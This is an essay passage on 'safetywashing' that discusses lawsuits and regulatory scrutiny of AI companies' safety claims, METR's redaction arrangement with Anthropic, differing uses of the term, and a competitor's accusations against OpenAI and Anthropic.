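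Comparing a company's promises with its conduct doesn't require a definition of safety. Nobody needs a theory of alignment to see that Microsoft's veto over mergers weakened OpenAI's promise to join forces with a rival. But the method is less useful for judging companies that promise little.

In October 2026 courts and outside evaluators were starting to make such comparisons. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that eight American states had sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. The states had to prove only that OpenAI's statements about the model were misleading, not that the model was dangerous in general. The claims were still untested. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expected the Federal Trade Commission to use voluntary safety statements in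 a similar way in an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

Neely also writes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has six people working with Anthropic's risk teams. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand redactions in categories it has defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This would meet Wagner's 2018 condition of independent oversight better than a company's own report does, though Anthropic still chooses the redaction categories.

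### The word in 2026

Four years after Scholl's post, the word had no single agreed meaning. In March 2026, LessWrong users were still linking to *Safetywashing* in an argument against the way companies evaluate AI. The same month, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cited the benchmark study of the same name. A reader who saw both could reasonably think the word meant a company's bad faith in the first and a statistical property of a test in the second.

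Many people make the complaint about companies in other terms. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. De, Lima and Zou wrote about power and legitimacy, and were as concerned with present harms as with future ones.

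Competitors also make this accusation. In September 2026, International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* reported that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety warnings to cover up negligence. Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla paper before running his own laboratory. His accusation combines the complaint researchers made over GPT-2, that OpenAI exaggerates danger, with the complaint that its precautions are inadequate. He would gain if customers believed him.
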